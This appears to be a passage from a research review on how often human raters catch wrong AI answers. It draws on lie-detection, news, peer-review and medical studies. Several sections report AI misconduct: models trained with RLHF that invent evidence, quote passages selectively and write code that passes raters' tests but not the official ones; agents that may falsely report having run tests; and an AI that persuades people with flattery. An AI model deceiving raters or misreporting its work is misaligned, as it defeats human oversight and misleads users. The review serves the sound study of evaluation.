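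Pandey and colleagues describe the result as statistically equivalent to chance, meaning that it is reliably below 0.60, which they had set as the lowest useful value. The confidence interval excludes 0.5, so the wording of the answers does contain some information, but too little to be useful. The same test on three other small models gave values between 0.54 and 0.64, so errors were somewhat easier to spot in some models than in others, but not easy in any.

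The audit tested classifiers that used only the form of an answer, whereas people can also judge its meaning. Someone who knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia doesn't need a stylistic clue to reject "Sydney". The figure of 0.55 is therefore relevant mainly to raters who don't know the subject and can't look it up. An answer of a few words also has hardly any style to examine. When the model wrote out its reasoning on school mathematics problems, response length alone had an AUROC of 0.68, probably because harder problems took more steps.

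A model's answers can also show signs that it is mistaken. Pandey and colleagues asked the model the same question five times and measured how well the answers agreed. Agreement separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.75 on trivia and 0.79 on mathematics, close to the values that Steyvers and colleagues found for the internal confidence of larger models. A model that is guessing will often give a different answer the next time, but a reader who sees only one answer can't tell that it is a guess. Withholding the answers that disagreed raised accuracy on one set of trivia questions from 43% to 83%, but left 72% of the questions unanswered.

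A statistical model that picks the right one of two agents 75.6% of the time performs about as well as a classifier with an AUROC of 0.76, so the traces of deception in RogueAI were much stronger than the traces of error in the audit. This fits the idea that liars have more to give away than people or systems that are merely wrong. But the two studies also differ in ways unrelated to lying. The RogueAI rule could use several answers of about 70 words from each agent, while the audit's classifiers had one short answer at a time. The models and languages were different too. A better test would use one model and one set of questions, and compare the wrong answers it gives by mistake with those it gives when told to deceive, matched for length and confidence.

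If the difference is real, it matters more for automated checks than for unaided raters. The players in RogueAI did little better than chance even though they could see fairly strong traces, so removing those traces could not have made them much worse.

### Do people judge bullshit less strictly than lies?

Many wrong answers from language models are closer to bullshit, in Frankfurt's sense, than to lies or honest mistakes. Frankfurt suggested in 1986 that bullshit does more harm than lying because people tolerate it more. The psychologist John Petrocelli has tested whether people also believe it more.

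*New psychology research reveals the insidious nature of bullshit* (Dolan, 2026) describes three experiments by Petrocelli, Rice and Curran. In the first, 204 students rated the truth of 42 statements, half of them false. The researchers told some students that the statements came from an average person, others a known liar, and others a known bullshitter, and explained the last two terms. Students believed the average person most and the liar least, and they found the statements significantly more believable from the bullshitter than from the liar.

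Part of this difference is reasonable, because a known liar's statement is probably false, while someone who doesn't care about the truth may happen to be right. The other two experiments, which combined the labels with repetition, are harder to explain this way.

In the second experiment, 293 students rated how interesting some statements were, then judged the truth of those statements and some new ones. Before or after the first reading, the researchers told them either that the author had included obvious lies or that the author was bullshitting, meaning writing with no regard for the truth. A warning before the first reading weakened the effect of repetition in every group. After a later warning, the students who heard about lies corrected their judgements, but those who heard about bullshit still found the repeated falsehoods more believable. A third experiment with 318 students found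 the same pattern, even though the researchers told everyone that exactly half of the statements were false, so the bullshit group had no reason to expect fewer falsehoods than the others.

The difference may also last. In an earlier study that Dolan describes, people read an advertisement for an invented gluten-free pizza and then learned that the advertiser was either a liar or a bullshitter. Two weeks later, those told the advertiser was a bullshitter liked the pizza more. *Bullshit Can be More Persuasive Than Lies* (Petrocelli, Seta and Seta, 2022) likewise reports that calling a source a bullshitter weakened a persuasive message less than calling it dishonest, both immediately and after a delay.

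Petrocelli points out that the experiments varied only the label, not the source's behavior. None of the sources was an AI system. If the labels work similarly for AI, a rater who thinks of a chatbot as a helper that sometimes makes things up will accept more of its answers than a rater who suspects it of lying. Warning raters of deception could therefore make them stricter but, like any general warning, would not help them find the wrong answers.

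### Is the rater thinking about truth at all?

*Automated Trust* (Levine, 2026) applies truth-default theory to AI. It opens with students who handed in references that an AI system had invented. Levine regards fact-checking as the best way to find out whether information is accurate, but people first have to think of doing it. The students probably accepted the references without considering whether they were real.

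The theory applies most directly to users, since a rater who has to mark an answer as correct or incorrect is already thinking about truth. But many raters are not asked about truth so directly. The contractors in OpenAI's Project Lily judged accuracy alongside clarity, warmth and helpfulness. Someone who compares two long replies on all of these qualities may never consider whether a date in the third paragraph is right. For tasks like this, the 47% catch rate for lies could be too optimistic, because the judges who achieved it had to consider honesty every time.

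Levine argues from theory and does not measure how often raters consider accuracy. A developer could test this fairly easily by giving the same replies to two groups of raters and asking one group to judge accuracy separately before choosing the better reply. If that group preferred the accurate reply more often, the other group had been overlooking errors it could find.

### How well do people judge claims they know something about?

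Experiments on news come closer to a rater's task in one important respect, because participants judge whether a headline is true, regardless of what its writer believed. They also usually know something about the subject, such as which politicians hold office or how vaccines work.

*Susceptibility to online misinformation* (Sultan, Tump and colleagues, 2024) pooled the raw data from 31 American experiments, in which 11,561 people made about 256,000 judgements about whether headlines were true. They were right 67.9% of the time, and almost as accurate on false headlines (67.2%) as on true ones (68.5%). These rates correspond to a d′ of about 0.93, nearly four times the average for lies, and an AUROC of about 0.74. People showed no truth bias overall, although in individual experiments they leaned strongly towards answering "true" or "false".

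*Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) covers 194,438 participants from 40 countries. People rated true news as more accurate than false news by 1.12 standard deviations, compared with about 0.40 on a similar measure for lies. They rated true news as more accurate in 298 of the 303 comparisons. Where individual data were available, 80% of participants gave true news higher ratings on average than false news.

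Participants also tended to be slightly too sceptical. They were better at recognising false news as false than true news as true, the reverse of the usual pattern with lies. Pfänder and Altay mention low trust in journalists and the social media format of many headlines as possible reasons. This fits Street's view that the bias towards believing others depends on what people expect of a source. Raters who often hear that chatbots make things up may not show much of this bias.

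Pfänder and Altay suggest that people are much better at telling true news from false than at detecting lies because news offers better cues. False news tends to be more sensational, surprising and politically slanted than true news, and the outlets people trust least publish more of it. But showing the source of a story made no significant difference to accuracy, so people must have relied largely on the content of the headlines.

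Participants were considerably more sceptical of headlines that favoured the other political side (by 0.78 standard deviations), but they were about equally good at telling true from false whichever side the headlines favoured. If this carries over to AI answers, a rater who dislikes an answer's political slant will be more likely to reject it, whether or not it is correct.

People hardly differ in their ability to detect lies, but Sultan and colleagues found that people who did well on a short test of analytical thinking were clearly better at telling true headlines from false ones, as were older people. Formal education had no clear effect, so requiring raters to have a degree might achieve little on its own. These are correlations, and nobody knows whether they hold for AI answers, but they make it more plausible that a developer could find better raters by testing candidates when the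 task draws on knowledge and reasoning.

The good results with headlines depend partly on which headlines researchers choose. Most of the false ones came from fact-checking websites, which have already picked out claims that are clearly false. In three of the papers in Pfänder and Altay's review, researchers instead collected headlines automatically as news outlets published them, and had participants and fact-checkers judge them soon afterwards. The 10,170 participants in those papers were worse at telling true from false than participants in the other papers, and believed too much instead of too little.

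Wrong answers from AI resemble these unselected headlines more than the famous falsehoods. Nobody picked them for being outrageous, and they rarely have the sensational tone that gives some false news away. When a language model gets a date wrong, for example, it is usually off by only a few years. The 68% figure is therefore probably too high for AI errors, even for raters with a good general knowledge of the subject.

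### How many errors do experts find in a long text?

A headline is a single claim, while an AI answer may contain dozens of correct statements and one mistake. Peer review is a better comparison for answers like that. Journals ask specialists to find the faults in a manuscript, and researchers have tested these reviewers by planting faults.

In 1998, Godlee and colleagues took a paper that a medical journal had accepted, added eight weaknesses, and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two. According to *The Peer Review Process*, a later review of research, no reviewer found more than five. It made no significant difference whether reviewers knew who the authors were or had to sign their reports.

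A larger trial gave similar results. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) gave 607 reviewers for the medical journal BMJ three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors in the methods. On average, the reviewers found 2.58 of the major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or between 29% and 33%. They knew the papers were part of a study, had three weeks for each one, and could have found the errors by reading carefully, without looking anything up.

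In *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004), reviewers who had attended a workshop or worked through a training package at home found an average of about three of the nine errors in the second paper, while untrained reviewers found 2.13. Six months later the difference was no longer significant.

The reviewers' overall verdicts were much better than their lists of errors. Given how bad the papers were, the right recommendation was to reject them, and 76% of the untrained reviewers did so with the second paper. This is less of a contradiction than it seems, because a reader needs to notice only one or two serious faults to reject a paper with nine. Suppose a reviewer has a 29% chance of spotting each error, and that spotting one does not affect the chance of spotting another. The chance of finding at least one of n errors is then:

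1 − (1 − 0.29)ⁿ

The chance of catching at least one error is 95% when there are nine, but only 29% when there is one. The 95% figure is too high, because some errors are more obvious than others and some reviewers are more careful. A rater should therefore find it easier to reject an answer that is wrong throughout than one with a single mistake in the middle. As AI systems improve, more of their wrong answers will presumably have just a single mistake.

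The reviewers may have noticed more errors than they wrote down. Schroter and colleagues acknowledge that some probably stopped looking once they had found enough to condemn the paper. But reviewers who dropped out of the trial had found fewer errors than those who stayed, so typical reviewers may be worse than the averages for the later papers suggest. The studies also included no sound papers for comparison, which makes it impossible to calculate d′ or to say how often the same reviewers would have objected to something correct.

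### Which comparison fits which rating task?

The most useful comparison depends on what the rater knows and how much of the answer there is to check. The table matches each group of results to the kind of rating task it most resembles.

| What people judged | How well they did | Most similar rating task |
|---|---|---|
| Statements by strangers who may be lying | 54% of verdicts correct, 47% of lies caught | Claims that the rater has no means of checking |
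| Two AI agents, one with permission to deceive (Candussio and colleagues) | 56.6% of choices correct | Questioning a system that may be concealing something |
| True and false headlines (Sultan and colleagues) | 68% of verdicts correct, 67% of false headlines caught | Short claims about familiar subjects |
| Papers with planted errors (Godlee and colleagues; Schroter and colleagues) | 25–33% of errors found | Long answers in the rater's own field |

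Lie detection experiments are particularly relevant to an AI agent's reports about its own work. For example, an agent might write that it ran all the tests on a program and that they passed. A rater who sees only this message has to judge a statement about an event that nobody else witnessed, as in the experiments. The comparison no longer holds if the rater can check the statement against a log of what the agent did.

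A question far outside the rater's field, such as a cardiology question for someone without medical training, is a less exact match, because someone with a reference book could check the answer. Without the book, the rater can judge only by the wording, and the audit gives little reason to think that the wording helps more than a liar's manner does, at least when the answer is short.

The results for headlines are a better guide for questions that an ordinary person could be expected to know something about, such as current events or everyday health. Even then, raters will probably catch fewer than two thirds of the wrong answers if the errors are subtle. For a long technical report or a large piece of code, the results for planted errors suggest that even a specialist will overlook most of the faults. An overall score for such a report might still be fairly accurate if bad reports have many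 more faults than good ones.

None of these comparisons quite fits the raters Wen and colleagues hired, who had the story but not enough time to read all of it. Raters who found the right passage could check the model's claim against it and reject a wrong answer with good reason, while the others had to rely on how convincing the model's paragraph sounded. How quickly a rater could find the passage probably mattered more than whether the model was lying or mistaken.

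## How often do people accept wrong AI answers?

In experiments where people judged AI answers directly, the average share of wrong answers they accepted ranged from a little over 20% to almost 90%, with most results between 40% and 70%. The results vary partly because the judges differed in how much they knew about the subject, and partly because some of the wrong answers came from models that researchers had trained to win approval.

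### Problems that people could not solve themselves

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, three researchers at Arizona State University tested people who mostly had no way to check an answer. They recruited 125 high-school graduates online and showed each of them eight mathematics, physics or chemistry problems from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. People who remember their school science can often follow a solution to such a problem but seldom solve one themselves. Each problem came with an answer from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from 2025, and four of the eight answers were wrong. Participants earned a fixed $3, plus 25 cents for each answer they correctly judged to be right or wrong.

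One group of 25 saw only the problem and the model's answer. They judged 53.8% of the answers correctly and accepted 60.9% of the right ones. Half the answers were right, so they must have caught about 47% of the wrong ones. The meta-analysis of lie detection found almost the same rates, with people correctly judging 54% of statements overall, 61% of truths and 47% of lies.

Such a close match is partly luck. The 25 people gave only eight verdicts each, or 200 in total, so the margin of error is about 7 percentage points for accuracy and 10 for the catch rate. The true margins are probably a little wider, because verdicts from the same person tend to be related. The paper's tables also disagree slightly, and one implies a catch rate of 45.8%. The results are compatible with both guessing and 60% accuracy, but they make it unlikely that people like these would catch three quarters of the wrong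 answers.

Accuracy was much higher than the average when participants said they knew the solution. Before seeing the model's answer, they said whether they knew the solution, might find it with more time, or could not solve the problem. When they said they knew it, 80% of their verdicts were correct, compared with 47% in the other two cases, which is no better than guessing. The 80% is imprecise because it is based on only about 40 of the 200 verdicts, but the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. As with news headlines, people who knew something about the subject did much better than people do when judging lies.

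### Do explanations inform people or only persuade them?

The other four groups, also of 25 people each, saw more than the answer. One group read the model's reasoning trace, which is the working a reasoning model writes out before it answers. Another read a summary of the trace, which is closer to what most commercial systems show. A third read an argument for the answer that a different model wrote afterwards, and the last read arguments for and against the answer. The d′ values in the table are approximations based on the acceptance rates.

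| What participants saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Verdicts correct | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | 0.16 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 0.44 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 0.54 |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 0.39 |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 0.57 |

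People who read a trace accepted more of the right answers than people who saw the answer alone, by about 15 points, and no more of the wrong ones. They were as accurate as people who read both sides. One-sided arguments raised acceptance of right answers by 14 points and of wrong answers by only 4 points. The researchers call both traces and one-sided arguments "persuasive but not informative", meaning that they lead people to accept more answers, whether right or wrong, but the results for traces do not fit that description.

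According to the paper's introduction, these explanations also significantly increased "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong. But false trust was highest, at 47.3%, among people who saw no explanation. The researchers attribute this to the participants knowing too little to judge an answer without an explanation.

These results don't prove that traces help, because the paper reports no significance tests or confidence intervals for these comparisons. With about 200 verdicts per group, two groups would need to differ in accuracy by roughly 10 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation, and the largest difference was under 7. People who read traces accepted more right answers, and that increase is just large enough to pass a similar test, but it is one of many comparisons, so it could still be due to chance. The experiment is too small to show whether traces inform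 people, persuade them, or do both.

The evidence for showing both sides is about as weak. People who read both sides accepted the fewest wrong answers, 7 points fewer than people who saw the answer alone, but the margin of error for that difference is about 14 points. The paper describes this as the only format that improved both acceptance rates, but by its own figures the summaries also improved both rates, though by less.

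A two-sided explanation could still plausibly work. In the paper's example, the model had solved an integral correctly, and the case against its answer listed only slips that a solver might have made, such as getting a sign wrong, without pointing to an actual mistake. A reader who notices that the objections are all hypothetical has some evidence that the answer is right, even if they can't solve the integral.

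After each verdict, participants also said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They said yes for 83% of the one-sided arguments but only 56.5% of the traces, even though the traces were the model's own working and a different model had written the arguments afterwards. When participants found a trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers, and the paper's figures imply that they accepted about 84% of the wrong ones. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted about 22% of the wrong ones. This difference is hard to interpret because participants gave their verdict first, and may have called a trace helpful because they had already decided that the answer was right.

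### Reading questions and code, with some chance to check

The 35 raters hired by Wen and colleagues had the text needed to answer each question, unlike the people who judged exam answers, but they had only three minutes to search it. A second group of ten computer science or electronic engineering students judged whether programs were correct. They had ten minutes for each program and could run it and write their own tests.

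Both groups judged answers from a model before and after RLHF, without knowing which version had produced them. The models were from 2023 and small, with about 7 billion parameters each. For the reading questions, Wen and colleagues trained one version with a reward model based on people's verdicts about similar arguments, and another with a reward model based on the votes of Arena's users. For code, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, because raters in a pilot study wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program.

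| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers accepted, before → after RLHF | Verdicts correct, before → after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 57.1% → 41.5% |
| Reading, votes of Arena users | 46.7% → 70.2% | 59.2% → 51.8% |
| Code, two easiest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 68.7% → 54.3% |

Before RLHF, raters caught more than half of the wrong answers to reading questions and about 70% of the wrong programs. Both rates are higher than the 47% for exam problems and for lies, which is expected because these raters could check the answers. After RLHF, they caught only 30% to 35% of the wrong reading answers and about half of the wrong programs. In the first row of the table, the raters' verdicts after RLHF were wrong more often than right.

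Raters' approval rose by 6 to 14 points in the three comparisons, while the share of correct answers barely changed. Anyone who tracked only approval would have thought the models were steadily improving.

The acceptance rates for wrong answers cover only the questions that a model got wrong both before and after training. Each reading question had just two possible answers, so both versions of the model gave the same wrong one, and only the argument for it changed. This makes the comparison a fairly clean test of how much a better argument helps a false claim. Raters accepted about 24 more wrong answers in every hundred after training.

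After RLHF, 71% and 76% of raters in the two reading comparisons made more mistakes, as did nine of the ten programmers, so a few gullible raters can't explain the result. The average increase was statistically significant in each comparison, though only just for code (p = 0.049). The raters also seem to have tried as hard as before. Readers used the full three minutes with both versions, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code (an average of 558 seconds, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests for it.

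Wen and colleagues read the arguments and the raters' comments to find out what had changed. The reading model invented evidence both before and after RLHF. Before RLHF, the invented evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, and some arguments began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which gave the mistake away. After RLHF, the arguments were consistent and the invented evidence looked relevant. In one case, a rater accepted a wrong answer about open-access journals because the model supported it with made-up economic statistics that seemed to come from the article. The model also quoted real passages selectively, which could mislead even a rater who looked them up.

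Before RLHF, the model's wrong programs typically failed the first test a rater wrote. After RLHF, some passed all three to five of the rater's tests but still failed the official ones, which averaged 34 per problem. The code also became harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so raters had to rely more on their tests. On one problem, the program from before RLHF passed 58% of the official tests and the one from after passed only 27%, but raters caught the error only in the first.

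Raters did not become less confident as their accuracy fell. On reading questions, they were more often 100% confident in wrong answers after the AI was trained with RLHF. The programmers more often chose 75%, perhaps because they knew that code for hard problems can have hidden bugs.

### Did ordinary training cause the rise?

Wen and colleagues describe their training as a standard form of RLHF and conclude that models can learn to mislead people without any developer intending it. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that much of the effect may come from major bugs in the setup.

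Chandna and colleagues object mainly to what the models could see during training on the reading task. The reward model never received the story, only the question, the two answers and the argument it was scoring, so it could only reward arguments for sounding right. The model in training received just the first 482 tokens of a story, about a tenth of the average length. When Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the shortened stories with the full ones, it judged that in nearly nine cases out of ten the shortened text lacked enough information to settle the question. In those cases, the model could only guess an answer and argue for it. When they reran the original training, the model learned to choose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question was.

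The code task had a milder version of the problem. The training setup cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest that the token limit encouraged dense code that was hard for raters to read, but they did not test this.

The researchers repeated the training on reading questions with the Arena-based reward. They replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, gave the full story to both the model and the reward model, and had the model reason before it answered. The share of correct answers rose to about 70% instead of staying near half. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, the model stayed close to chance, although its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. The missing text explains why the original model failed to learn the right answers, but the choice of model or the wording of the instructions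 also seems to have mattered.

The original researchers replied that the flaws in the reward model were part of the design. They said that raters with only a few minutes cannot check a long article, so a reward model that was not given the article was meant to stand in for them. They added that widely used training software commonly cuts off long texts, and that they had neither instructed the model to deceive people nor rewarded it for doing so. Chandna and colleagues object that the paper never mentioned this part of the design, and that a developer who noticed such problems would fix them.

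Neither side disputes that the raters accepted these wrong answers. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the experiment with people, and they did not retrain the code model or the reading model with the other reward. The two sides disagree about whether ordinary RLHF produces answers like these, and the critics have the stronger case for the reading task. The reward model had to judge answers without the story, which is a greater disadvantage than having the story but only three minutes. The raters judged the untrained model's answers correctly 57% to 59% of the time, so even hurried people could provide some information about which answers were right, and the reward model lacked that information.

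More important for a developer, the two sets of results also agree that the model learned to persuade when the reward could not depend on the truth, and to be right more often when it could. In a further experiment, Wen and colleagues likewise found that a model rewarded for actual correctness gave more correct answers and misled raters far less often when it was wrong. Whether RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing therefore depends a good deal on how well the people providing the reward can check the answers. They may check them well when a question is short and has a source attached. But the original experiment may be less artificial than its critics suggest for cases like a cardiology question that a rater isn't allowed to skip.

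### Laypeople judging medical answers

Medical advice is a good test because most people know something about common symptoms but could not confirm a diagnosis. Two studies have measured how often laypeople accept wrong medical answers from AI, and their results differ widely.

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3, a language model from 2020, answer 150 patient questions that doctors had already answered on a health website. Four physicians rated the accuracy of each AI answer as "yes", "maybe" or "no". The researchers classed 44% of the AI answers as low in accuracy, mostly because at least three of the four physicians had chosen "maybe" or "no". They then showed 96 laypeople ten questions each, with an answer from either a doctor or the AI, without saying which.

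The participants called 95% of the high-accuracy AI answers valid and 87% of the low-accuracy ones, so they caught only 13% of the low-accuracy answers. They were also about as willing to follow the low-accuracy AI advice as the other advice. On average, they rated their willingness at 3.85 out of 5 for low-accuracy AI answers, 4.00 for high-accuracy ones and 3.68 for doctors' answers.

The 87% overstates how often people accepted advice that was plainly wrong. An answer that three physicians marked "maybe" could be vague or incomplete without being false. The physicians rating the answers also knew that an AI had written them, which seems to have made them stricter, so some "low-accuracy" answers may have been more accurate than their label suggests. In a follow-up, physicians who knew the source rated the AI's answers as less accurate than the doctors', while physicians who didn't know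 saw no significant difference.

Participants accepted 81% of the doctors' answers, a lower share than for either group of AI answers, though the difference from the low-accuracy group was not significant. They also found the doctors' answers harder to understand, rating them 3.97 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.48 and 4.58 for the two groups of AI answers. Some of the doctors' replies were hasty notes with typing errors, so clearer writing may have made the AI's answers more believable. But the doctors' answers also differed from the AI's in content, and their standard readability scores did not differ significantly.

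In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) found that people judged AI answers much better. They asked 115 people, mostly from Germany, Britain and Switzerland, to read 15 short exchanges with a chatbot about chest pain, a rash, a headache with disturbed vision, heartburn, or a child with a high fever. Ten of the replies were accurate and five were not. Participants used a seven-point scale to rate how far they agreed that the advice in each reply was accurate.

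| Subject of the inaccurate advice | Judged it accurate | Neutral | Judged it inaccurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headache with disturbed vision | 36% | 23% | 42% |
| Chest pain | 27% | 31% | 42% |
| Rash | 22% | 20% | 58% |
| Child with high fever | 17% | 11% | 71% |
| Heartburn | 11% | 12% | 77% |

On average, 23% of participants accepted a piece of wrong advice and 75% accepted a piece of right advice. If "neutral" counts as not accepting, d′ is about 1.4, far above the values for lies and exam problems. Participants did best on heartburn, which many people have had, and worst on headaches with disturbed vision, where a layperson is less likely to know which symptoms are dangerous.

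This result is probably too favourable. Denecke and Gabarron had an AI write the inaccurate replies on request, and these errors may be cruder than those in ordinary AI answers. They judged the accuracy of the replies themselves, without a clinician. Every participant could also compare three replies about each complaint. With only five inaccurate replies, one obvious blunder changes the average a good deal.

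The two studies therefore differ in how wrong the wrong answers were. Laypeople rejected most of the deliberately inaccurate advice that an AI wrote about familiar complaints in one study, but hardly any of the advice that physicians found doubtful in the other. Current systems are more likely to make the second kind of mistake, since a model that passes medical exams seldom makes errors about common complaints such as heartburn. It seems reasonable to expect raters without medical training to catch fewer than half of these mistakes, although neither study measures this directly.

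Participants in Denecke and Gabarron's survey generally thought the chatbot sounded confident even when its answers were worded tentatively, and tone had little influence on whether they would follow the advice. Age, prior use of chatbots and people's confidence in their own health knowledge were not significantly associated with trust. The 15 exchanges did not vary tone separately from accuracy, so the survey is weaker evidence about tone than the experiments in which researchers changed only the wording.

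In real life people could check the advice, but many don't. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which people who could use an AI to answer medical questions checked facts significantly less and did worse. Supporting material doesn't always help. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people who vetted AI answers with an AI-written explanation relied on it too much and became less accurate.

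### Can a wrong answer displace what people know?

Knowing the subject may help people less once they can see the AI's answer. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments, asking 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always decline to answer. Some could also consult an AI, and the researchers chose the questions and the model so that its advice was nearly always wrong.

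In the third of these experiments, people without the AI answered 28% of the questions correctly, and people with it answered only 10% correctly. With the AI, average confidence rose from about 30 to 76, and the share of questions people declined to answer fell from 17% to 1%. In another experiment, the advice appeared automatically, as an AI's answer does for a rater, and the share of "I don't know" responses fell from 35% to 1%.

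People with the AI did slightly better when they earned 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. They asked it for advice less often and got 17% of the questions right instead of 10%. People without the AI got 33% right. Marcoccia and colleagues also describe experiments by Shaw and Nave in which people who consulted a faulty AI became less accurate and more confident. Neither payment nor time pressure removed the effect.

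These participants were answering questions, not judging answers, and they had no particular reason to suspect the AI. Following it would have been sensible if it had been as reliable as such systems usually are, and several leading models did answer most of the film questions correctly. Raters know that an answer may be wrong, which should help. But at least some participants gave up a correct answer that they would have given on their own, and became more confident in doing so. If raters behave similarly, they will often not press an "unsure" button on the rating form when they don't know the answer.

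### Do people notice a system that keeps being wrong?

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people grow suspicious of an unreliable AI, as a rater who sees hundreds of its answers might. Participants first answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, each with two possible answers. The questions were hard, and students in a trial run got only 47% of them right. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an AI, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers afterwards.

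The researchers told the AI which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time, or never, depending on the group. In the fifth, the AI might argue for either answer, and the researchers measured how much influence it still had.

When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, an AI that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, compared with 21% for one that had always been wrong. Without that feedback, the AI that had always been wrong persuaded people 48% of the time and the one that had always been right 38% of the time, a difference that was not statistically significant.

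Persuasion in a conversation differs from acceptance by a rater. These participants had committed to an answer beforehand, which probably made them harder to persuade, but the AI could reply to their objections, which made it more persuasive. Conversations worked better than a bare statement of the answer, and flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success. People who enjoy thinking hard about problems resisted best. The AI was somewhat more persuasive when it argued for the truth, but only with participants who were already very confident in their answer.

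Raters probably still need feedback, since the students who guessed strangers' weights also failed to tell good advisors from bad ones without it. People in Jones and colleagues' experiments relied heavily on the AI from the beginning and relied on it less only after seeing it fail. They also trusted it more than human advisors, by 83% to 65% in the last experiment.

Raters who know the subject may not need feedback. Jones and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people adjusted to a poor human advisor without feedback, for instance when the advisor's guesses were much less accurate than their own. A cardiologist reading an AI system's answers about heart drugs would soon notice if the system were unreliable, because each mistake would contradict something the cardiologist knows.

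## What raises the share of wrong answers that people catch?

A developer who wants raters to catch more wrong answers can train them, hire specialists, allow more time, or show them more than the answer itself. As with warnings, a higher catch rate may only mean that raters have become more suspicious, so the share of right answers they still accept matters too.

### Training people to detect lies

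Training may modestly improve people's ability to detect lies, though early research suggested it had little effect. *Does Training Improve the Detection of Deception?* (Hauch, Sporer and colleagues, 2016) combined 30 studies that compared trained judges with untrained ones, and found that training raised accuracy by an average of 0.33 standard deviations. Judges typically assessed about 20 statements, so if their scores differed only by luck, one standard deviation would be about 11 percentage points, and training would raise accuracy by about 4 points, from 54% to 58%.

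The effect depended on what the judges learned:

| Content of the training | Improvement in accuracy (g) | Number of studies |
|---|---|---|
| What the speaker says | 0.65 | 7 |
| A combination of methods | 0.34 | 9 |
| Body language and voice | 0.28 | 10 |
| Only whether each verdict was right | 0.19 | 4 |

Judges trained in what speakers say learned to look for features such as detail, logical structure and admissions of forgetting, which are somewhat more common in true accounts. By the same rough calculation, this training would add about 7 points. Judges given feedback on their verdicts learned whether they were right, but not which features of the statement they should have noticed. This feedback had no clear effect once the researchers removed one unusual study.

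Eleven of the studies reported accuracy on lies and truths separately. Trained judges caught more lies (by 0.42 standard deviations) and accepted about as many truths as before (0.06, not significantly different from zero). They therefore got better at telling lies from truths, but also became more suspicious. Judges who learned signs of lying improved only on lies, while those who learned signs of truth improved mostly on truths. Effects ranged from −0.67 to 1.42 across studies, and averaged 0.20 in unpublished studies and 0.37 in published ones.

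The most effective training may not transfer to AI answers. It assumes that memories of real events differ from invented accounts. A language model has no memories of lived events, and it can add detail to a false answer as easily as to a true one. The model that Wen and colleagues trained invented relevant-looking statistics to support wrong answers, so a rater who had learned to trust detail might accept more wrong answers. Raters would need to learn other signs, such as the kinds of claims that models tend to invent.

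### Specialists and time

*Who Can Best Catch a Liar?* (Aamodt and Custer, 2006), which covered 108 studies, found that neither experience nor education significantly improved lie detection. Bond and DePaulo also found no significant benefit from experience. Expertise should matter much more when the rater can work out the answer.

GPQA, a 2023 set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, was an early test of how much expertise helps. Specialists answered 65% correctly. Skilled people from other fields got only 34%, although they could search the web and spent more than half an hour per question on average. The benefit can be quite narrow. In *ChemExplain* (2026), eight chemists averaged 73.3% on 600 hard chemistry questions, but one reached 94.1% on questions from his own area.

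Experience helps much less when nobody can work out the answer in advance. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) asked 15 practitioners to predict the results of A/B tests, which show two versions of something, such as a web page, to different users to see which does better. All had run such tests for at least two years. They were right 48.5% of the time, no better than chance, and 49.3% of the time when they were highly confident. Even a well-qualified rater is probably in a similar position when judging an AI system's forecast.

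These people answered questions instead of judging someone else's answers. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) used a task closer to a rater's, in which PhD-level specialists checked claims in long AI-written reports on subjects they had published on. The test included 143 hidden claims whose accuracy was already known, and Huang and colleagues had inserted an error in 120 of them. The specialists knew they had to pass hidden tests to receive full pay.

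Without AI help, the specialists judged 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. Someone who rejected every claim would have scored 84%, because that share of the claims was wrong. The specialists gave 87 correct verdicts, and at most 23 of these can have been about accurate claims, so they caught between 53% and 73% of the errors. That is better than the 47% for lies, but by less than one might expect from people working in their own field.

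The specialists then saw an AI system's verdicts and evidence, and decided whether to revise their own verdicts where the two disagreed. Their accuracy rose to 80.4%, compared with 72.7% for the AI alone. Specialists who had been wrong switched to the AI's correct verdict in 32 of 40 cases, while those who had been right switched to its wrong verdict in only 4 of 23. After two more rounds with stronger AI systems, accuracy reached 90.9%. Some of this gain may have come from looking at the same claims again.

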